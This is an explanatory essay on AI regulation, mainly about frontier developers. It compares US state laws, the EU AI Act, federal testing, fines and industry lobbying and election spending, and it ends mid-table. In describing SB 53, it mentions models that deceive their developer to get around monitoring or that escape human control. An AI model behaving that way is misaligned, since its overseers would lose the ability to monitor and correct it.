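# Is the greater danger from AI too little regulation or too much?

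## The two claims and the terms of the dispute

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, official orders and technical standards that control how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Since 2023, much of the argument about regulation has concerned a few leading companies, and whether governments are more likely to regulate too little or too much. One camp expects governments to leave these companies almost free of outside constraint because the companies are rich and politically connected. The other expects governments to slow or stop a useful technology, and perhaps to help the largest companies in the process.

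The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because one model may write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a virus, a rule on the model affects all of these uses. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, treats a model as frontier when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and puts its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, so the change exempted developers with revenue between those two figures from the heavier duties.

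### From money to harm

The first claim has four steps.

1. Frontier developers have or can raise enormous sums, and their executives have easy access to heads of government.
2. The companies turn money and access into influence. They hire lobbyists, supply the experts on whom officials rely, and pay into super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.
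3. Lawmakers drop, delay or dilute rules. They may settle for a voluntary commitment, a promise that no law compels a company to keep, or vote for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.
4. A developer under weak rules takes a risk that a worthwhile rule would have stopped, and other people bear the harm.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the power and money on offer make AI so tempting that humanity will struggle to "impose any restraints on it at all" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, January 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, says that the industry and its allies have persuaded governments that regulation and innovation are opposites, and that officials have let companies help set the standards for testing their own products.

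The fourth step depends on an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage while Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so at least $4.2 trillion of the loss stays with the victims. A precaution that removed a 1 percent chance of that attack would be worth up to $50 billion to society but only $8 billion to the company's owners, who would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on it. Owners would still pay something to avoid losing everything, though far less than the harm, so Ball goes slightly too far when he concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such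 catastrophes.

One of these steps can be true while another is false. Rules can be weak for reasons other than influence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei blames the pace of legislatures, since Congress can take several years to act on a technology that changes within months. And companies might lobby successfully against a rule that would not have prevented any harm.

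### From rules to lost benefits

The second claim begins with a government that makes companies do or prove something before they may build or sell.

1. The requirement brings a compliance cost, which is what a company spends in money, staff and time to meet a rule. It also brings uncertainty about what the regulator will accept.
2. Some companies and investors stay out. Others release their products later, or in fewer versions and places.
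3. With fewer products in use, engineers and customers find out more slowly what works and what fails.
4. The technology is less useful than it would have been, and people go without medicines, services or income that it would have brought them.

Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of light rules for new technology, set out this chain in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the Technology Liberation Front blog. His argument depends mostly on the third step. Products improve through trial and error, so a rule that forbids trials also stops people from discovering errors. This applies to safety as well, because a regulator who tries to list the dangers in advance will miss those that nobody anticipated. Thierer holds that people can discover some of a technology's harms only by using it and learning from the results. The losses at the end of the chain are hard to count, because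 nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt product would have cured.

The argument that regulation does harm by delaying AI products assumes that those products would have done more good than harm. Regulation may also protect the large companies it targets, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can. This protection can also come from regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to constrain.

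### What a rule can require, and of whom

How much either chain matters depends on the kind of rule. Regulation takes five main forms.

- Disclosure obliges a company to publish information. SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will test for and limit severe risks from its models.
- Testing obliges a company to let someone examine its model. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
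- Licensing forbids release until an authority approves. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that could require such approval for certain models, as White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* in September 2026.
- Liability after harm lets a company release what it likes and makes it pay if the product injures someone. The European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.
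- A ban forbids an activity outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The forms of regulation overlap. A test becomes a licence once the government can block a model that fails, a power Amodei proposes. A loosely defined ban may prohibit ordinary work. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training process.

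Rules also differ in whether they govern the development of AI or its use. A rule on development governs how a company trains, tests and releases a model, regardless of what customers then do with it. A rule on use governs what a bank, a hospital or a criminal does with the model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for rules on use in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, the firm compares AI to computers, pointing out that no law dictates how to build a computer but the law does prohibit using one to hurt somebody. The comparison's weak point is that some users are beyond the reach of any court, and others will have done the damage by the time a court acts.

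Some writers take positions between the two claims. Kristian Stout, a legal scholar, objects to governing AI as a single thing. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he proposes asking first where a risk attaches, and considers identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. Ball would put some controls in the physical world, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He admitted to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a determined person could evade a screening threshold of 50 nucleotides by ordering pieces of 49, and he relies on several such imperfect barriers in a row. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on powerful models, as its example of regulating models, and HB 1709, a Texas bill, as its example of regulating uses. It then proposed regulating the developer as a company, which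 would cover matters such as secrecy and sabotage by insiders that don't belong to any single model or use.

### Permission first, or remedies afterwards

In this dispute, a "libertarian" path means that companies may build and release AI without prior permission, while courts and markets deal with harm afterwards. Thierer calls this permissionless innovation and would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a new technology. Lawsuits for injury or breach of contract, product recalls and consumer protection would all remain. He also accepts strict controls in advance where harm is, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, but he denies that most AI fits that description.

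Ball stated the position most briefly in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025: "you should be able to develop new technology and release it", provided that you are not reckless or grossly negligent. He thinks good rules come about in this order: people use a technology, some of them suffer harm and sue, companies settle on standards that reflect the experience, and governments eventually write those standards into law. He expected this to take a decade or more for general AI models.

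His opponent was Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology. Tegmark accepted the sequence for cars and fire. He objected that technology grows more powerful, and that above some level of power, learning from mistakes stops being a good strategy. With hydrogen bombs, he said, people saw that "one mistake was one too many". He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, is also above that level. The worry is irreversible adoption, meaning the use of a technology that nobody can withdraw once it proves harmful.

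Ball conceded that lawsuits work badly against tail risks, harms of low probability and enormous size, because no company could pay the damages. They still disagreed about whether a regulator could do better. Tegmark wanted the state to set a target and let companies decide how to meet it, as with nuclear reactors, whose builders must show by calculation that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Ball replied that aviation regulators certify turbine blades and management procedures rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent for a general-purpose model. He also expected an agency with power over such a general technology to go beyond preventing catastrophes, because industries threatened by AI would press it to reject models that eliminate jobs.

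The dispute also depends on when dangerous systems will arrive. If they are decades away, a slow accumulation of court cases and standards may be enough. If they arrive within three years, which Tegmark thought possible, the standards will come too late. But Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict precaution may push development into countries with less oversight, in which case acting early would not ensure safety either.

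### Two errors

Under-regulation means that weak or missing rules allow harms that a worthwhile rule would have prevented. Over-regulation means that rules do more harm, through delay, expense and lost uses, than they prevent. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened under a different rule, so the evidence for either is often indirect, and people use formal models to compare the two.

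The number of laws doesn't show whether a country regulates AI too little or too much. Tegmark complained in the debate that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. Ball answered that those rules govern the restaurant, while nobody regulates the computers that helped to bring it the ham. Counting laws cannot settle that exchange, because a hundred duties to publish documents may constrain a developer less than one power to block a release. Old laws also inflate the total, so a country with many laws may still lack the one it needs. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe many American laws that legislators wrote for other industries and that officials now stretch to cover technology companies.

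The count can also understate regulation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up what it called voluntary testing of frontier models. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this amounted to compulsory approval in advance, because the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, which is on the political left, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Although Congress had passed no licensing law, a libertarian path no longer fully describes American practice.

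The definitions apply to particular rules, so one country can make both errors at once. It might put light duties on the development of the most dangerous models and heavy ones on a clinic that wants software to sort its appointments. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous frontier model, but for downstream uses of AI he worries more about regulators slowing progress. His main example is medicine, where a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process and where he expects AI to produce many more candidates. Ball writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic misuse. AI Now argues that talk of future catastrophe has drawn attention away from faulty and discriminatory systems that already hurt people. Ball would leave these uses to existing law.

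The same rule can also go from being too much regulation to too little, or the reverse, as the technology changes. Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he doubted that the next models would do much to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI then released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and he changed his estimate because it did better in biology and computer security. A year later he supported SB 53, a narrower bill on similar risks.

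### Who holds which view

Among those who fear too little regulation, AI Now stresses corporate power and present harms, while Tegmark stresses the loss of control over superintelligence. Casar, Sanders's partner in the proposed ban, wants a new federal agency and a pause on the most dangerous research.

Others in government, business and research institutes fear too much regulation. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, prefers product liability to an approval system, and called the alarm about AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Vice President JD Vance rejects what he calls a "one-world governance structure". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that a federal AI law would have to pass through, thinks it naive to limit American companies and expect China to follow. Michael Kratsios, a US technology adviser,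 pressed other governments for lighter rules, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz speaks for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants permissionless innovation as the default for most algorithms. The Center for Data Innovation argues against an approval requirement in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026).

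Frontier developers are not uniformly opposed to regulation. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all called in writing for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on aviation safety regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded body overseen by the government, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. All three companies already employ the lawyers and security staff that such a system would require, and critics suspect that this is partly why they support it.

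## What the law now requires of frontier developers

No federal or state law in the United States yet requires the outside testing that the heads of all three companies have asked for. The country has no comprehensive federal AI law (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), and no statute requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. But California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union can fine a developer a share of its worldwide revenue.

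### California's pattern

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions almost word for word.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full definition. It covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software and lost jobs, however many people they affect.

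A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million a year, must do the following.

- It must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
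- With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outsiders played in them.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally, normally every three months.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

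SB 53 also requires developers with less revenue to report incidents and publish a shorter report with each frontier model, although its fines apply only to large developers. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover and leaves the content to the developer. A company that sets a very high threshold for biological risk and publishes it has complied. The company can loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But breaking its own framework is a violation, so a commitment that used to be voluntary is now enforceable.

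The reporting duty also has a gap. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it until such harm occurred. The law is stricter about deception by the model itself. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it even if no one has been hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

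Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives no official the power to block, delay or reverse the release of a model.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. The Act also creates a permanent office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which the large developers fund. The office can write detailed rules and add reporting requirements, so New York can tighten its disclosure duties without passing another law.

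Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act does not empower the office to reject one because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For breaches of the main duties, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Legislators originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

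The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is meant to provide one. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and why. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

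These audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they will not establish that a model is safe. An auditor compares the developer's conduct with the law's disclosure duties and the developer's own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The fines match New York's, and failing to commission the audit is a violation. Neither the auditor nor the state can stop a release. California followed in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that outline a system for independent audits of AI.

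### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU AI Act covers American developers too. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model, according to European Commission guidance. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, and comply with copyright law, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the Union, have additional duties. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

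Only the European Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Unlike any of the three American states, it can also request under its *Article 93* that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply risks the fine. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a recall may come after the harm.

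The Act places separate duties on high-risk systems, which include AI in sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. These duties include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. They fall mainly on the company that sells the hiring tool, which may have built it on another company's model. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay temporarily loosens the EU's control over uses of AI, but the duties on the underlying general-purpose models still apply.

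### Voluntary testing and federal power

Federal testing before release is formally voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit new models to the government. The director of the National Security Agency then uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may also give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. By June, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, review their models. News of the voluntary framework the order called for came in August.

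A company that declines to take part breaks no law, but the government has other means of pressure, some of them binding. In June the Commerce Department began to require export licences for certain Anthropic models, while allowing their release to approved partners. A model that anyone can use over the internet also reaches foreigners, so an export rule can restrict a public release at home. Ball therefore has some reason to describe the system as compulsory approval in advance.

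For those who fear too little regulation, the drawback of this arrangement is that it doesn't guarantee anyone will test the next model, because a developer may decline and a later president may revoke the order. It also lets the government restrict a product on the basis of tests that its maker may not see, which is a problem for those who fear too much regulation. A statute could fix both problems by making the tests compulsory and setting out the grounds on which an official may block a release.

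The bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 could become such a statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, says the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so developers would have fewer sets of rules to follow, but the federal rules could be much stronger or much weaker than the ones they replaced. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

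### The law that applies anyway

Most law that binds AI companies was not written for AI. If a model injures someone, the victim can sue for negligence or under product liability law. Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, launched a campaign called Operation AI Comply against deceptive claims about AI products. California, New York and Illinois expressly left these duties and remedies in place when they passed their frontier laws.

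General law covers many harms that the frontier laws leave out, including injuries to a single person. But a victim usually has to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the injury. The developer of a general-purpose model can often blame someone else, such as the criminal who misused it or the firm that built an app on it. The New York State Senate text expressly preserves a developer's right to make that argument. The EU's new product liability rules ease part of the victim's burden by imposing strict liability, which means the victim need not prove that the company was careless.

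### What the fines cost a large developer

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, equals about ten and a half minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation equals about half an hour. The daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement, $1,000, is less than one second's revenue.

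The EU's maximum for the same company is 3 percent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is about 11 days of revenue. The company would have to break New York's law 501 times, and pay the maximum each time, to owe as much. The gap widens as a company grows, because New York's maximum is fixed. For a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue. If the companies with the most powerful models also earn the most, a fixed maximum is the smallest share of revenue for them.

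Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how much the company gains from the violation. Suppose the company's safety framework calls for another week of tests before a release, and the delay would cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. If the fine were its only reason to comply, the company would skip the tests even if it were certain to pay New York's $1 million. In the EU, a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $15 million, enough to make the company wait. This comparison somewhat overstates the EU's deterrent, because the Commission can impose much less than the maximum.

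Defenders of the state laws can reply that the fine is only part of the penalty. A lawsuit by an attorney general is public, and customers, insurers and investors may react to it more strongly than the fine alone would justify. A person injured by a model could also use the breach as evidence that the developer skipped a precaution its own framework required, and the $1 million limit does not apply to damages in an ordinary injury case. For a company that sells to banks and hospitals, a finding that it lied about safety could cost far more than half an hour's revenue.

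This reply is convincing only if someone discovers the breach. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws in all three states, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. In California and New York, discovery therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers and on what the company itself discloses. Illinois's audits should make discovery more likely from 2028. Until then, a small fine and a low chance of detection are a weak deterrent to a company willing to risk its reputation.

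The table sets out the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers; lighter duties for other frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | None |
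| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million | None on safety grounds |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Filing from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million | None on safety grounds |
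| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Any provider on the EU market | Documentation; copyright compliance; extra duties for systemic risk | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Submit models for testing; up to 30 days' early access | No fine | None in the testing scheme; export licences can restrict access |

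## How AI companies spend money and use access to gain influence

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and the fines in the state laws are small for a large developer. People who fear too little regulation blame such gaps on the industry's money and connections. Political economists have a general theory of how an industry uses its wealth to get favourable rules, and the November 2026 congressional elections offer a test of part of it.

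### Why a small group can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost four companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $4 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has reason to spend many millions fighting it. A citizen would gain only $20, and would get it whether or not she wrote to her representative, so most citizens leave the work to others.

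Steven Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, draws on Olson in *Regulating AI* (2025) to argue that anyone predicting a political outcome should weigh the interest groups on each side and pay less attention to opinion polls. He describes regulating a new industry as a race. Officials who already knew the right rules could impose them before the industry became powerful. But nobody yet knows the right rules for AI, and officials learn mainly by watching what happens when people use the technology, so they have to let the industry grow to find out how to regulate it. Growth also gives the industry political power, and by the time officials know which rule they want, companies may be able to block it.

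Slowing the industry's growth would not necessarily help. Suppose officials would understand AI's harms once the industry's revenue reached $500 billion a year, but the industry could block a law once its revenue reached $300 billion. The industry would be able to block the law before officials understood the harms, whether it took three years or thirty to grow. Officials could avoid this by learning more from tests and less from accidents, though Callander thinks laboratories can teach them only a limited amount about a technology's effects on society. Otherwise, they would have to weaken the connection between an industry's size and its power.

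Callander identifies four sources of that power.

- Numbers are the votes of people who work in the industry, or in businesses that supply it or depend on it.
- Message is how much sympathy the public has for the industry.
- Money pays for campaigns, and so delivers votes indirectly.
- Coverage is where the industry's votes are, since the electoral system makes some places matter more than others.

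Frontier developers clearly have money, but they have far fewer employees who could help them gain political influence than carmakers or hospitals do, and many of those employees live around San Francisco rather than across the country.

Callander suggests that a legislature could put more distance between markets and politics by handing AI to an independent agency. Congress can overrule an agency only by passing a law, which a minority of senators can usually block. The industry might capture the agency instead, so Callander also suggests creating a new one for AI early. He asks how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. At the least, he would assign AI clearly to one existing agency, so that companies cannot shop around for the friendliest regulator.

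The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. A regulator might keep the businesses with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that companies in a divided industry would lobby against each other and, in the process, reveal what they know about the technology. But he and H. Li found that companies are reluctant to tell officials what they know about potential harms, and that more competition in the market makes this problem worse.

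### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. In 2025 the top technology and AI companies together spent more than $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry, and Amazon spent $17.9 million. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total, and OpenAI spent nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Issue One, a political reform group, reported a lower total of $71 million, but it counted eight companies and left out Amazon and Apple.

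The younger companies are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Issue One (2026) found that a group of 11 large technology companies and their trade associations increased their combined spending by only 10 percent over the same six months. Meta's 2026 figures in the table come from Fortune (2026) and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

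| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in January–March; $5.9 million in July–September |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million in January–June |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million in January–June |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million in January–June |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates that this was 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, but the amounts in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) add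 up to about $3.8 million. The two counts probably include different filings, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact level.

A company's lobbying total covers every subject it lobbies on. Google's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, and Apple's on patents and app stores. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work alone in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

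These sums are tiny compared with what the companies are worth. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and each company spent about 0.0003 percent of that on lobbying in 2025. If a law would reduce a company's value by just 0.1 percent, or $1 billion, a 1 percent chance of stopping it would be worth $10 million. A company can have good reason to lobby even if it expects to fail, so heavy spending does not prove that lobbying works.

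The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic lobbies too, and its chief executive wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Access to officials

The AI industry gains some of its influence through personal contact with officials and some through donations. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, says the industry began giving heavily in late 2024. Donald Trump had just won the presidency and dropped the customary limits on inaugural donations. Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to the inaugural fund, as did Sam Altman personally. The center argues that this early giving clearly won the industry favorable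 policies. But Trump had already promised during the campaign to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, so some of those policies would probably have come without the gifts.

People also move between the companies and the government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Michael Kratsios, the adviser who pressed other governments for lighter rules, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Campaign groups also recruit from politics. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the industry's largest super PAC network, was once chief of staff in the New York governor's office. These moves give officials colleagues who understand the technology and companies a sympathetic hearing, and the two effects are hard to separate because the same person brings both.

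On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. Earlier that month, he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes the accord as a voluntary measure. Few critics of the industry could expect a similar meeting. Still, access doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. Three months earlier, the same administration had begun to require export licences for some of Anthropic's models.

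### Two election networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

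Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Callander had described as an alarming precedent. Sledge (2026) explains the method in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The industry collects a very large fund, spends it against candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and supports friends in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry, so an industry with an unpopular message can campaign on a popular one. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, for example, AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies (Fortune, 2026).

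Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The company gave another $20 million in July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

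Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections, according to Sledge. Even with this condition, a gift that covers a group's policy work frees the group to spend other donors' money on campaigns. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported a candidate for Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

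Meta finances its own super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and it shares another with Google that focuses on California's legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that groups on both sides of the dispute over AI rules also tried to influence some state races. State races may be a sensible target for a company that wants light rules, because the only American laws on frontier models are state laws.

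Published industry totals differ because they measure different things. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to nonprofits that can hide their donors. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference is money that groups kept, such as the just over $20 million Leading the Future had left, or could not spend on candidates, such as Anthropic's $40 million, because of the condition attached to it. Staff, policy advertising and state campaigns may account for much of the rest. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, by the technology writer Molly White (2026), gives a larger figure of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the crypto industry.

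By late June, groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, while advocates of lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the public's side to be poor and badly organised, but here it had a rich ally, though one with commercial interests of its own.

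### The Alex Bores primary

Most of the early money went into the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, held on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Newsday reported his warning that such spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Groups on the other side then spent even more supporting him than Leading the Future had spent opposing him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

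Reported spending on the race ranges from under $10 million to $27 million. The lowest figure, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, is undated and probably leaves out the last of the spending, since it is so far below the others.

| Source | What it counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | AI super PACs (undated count) | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | $9.7 million |
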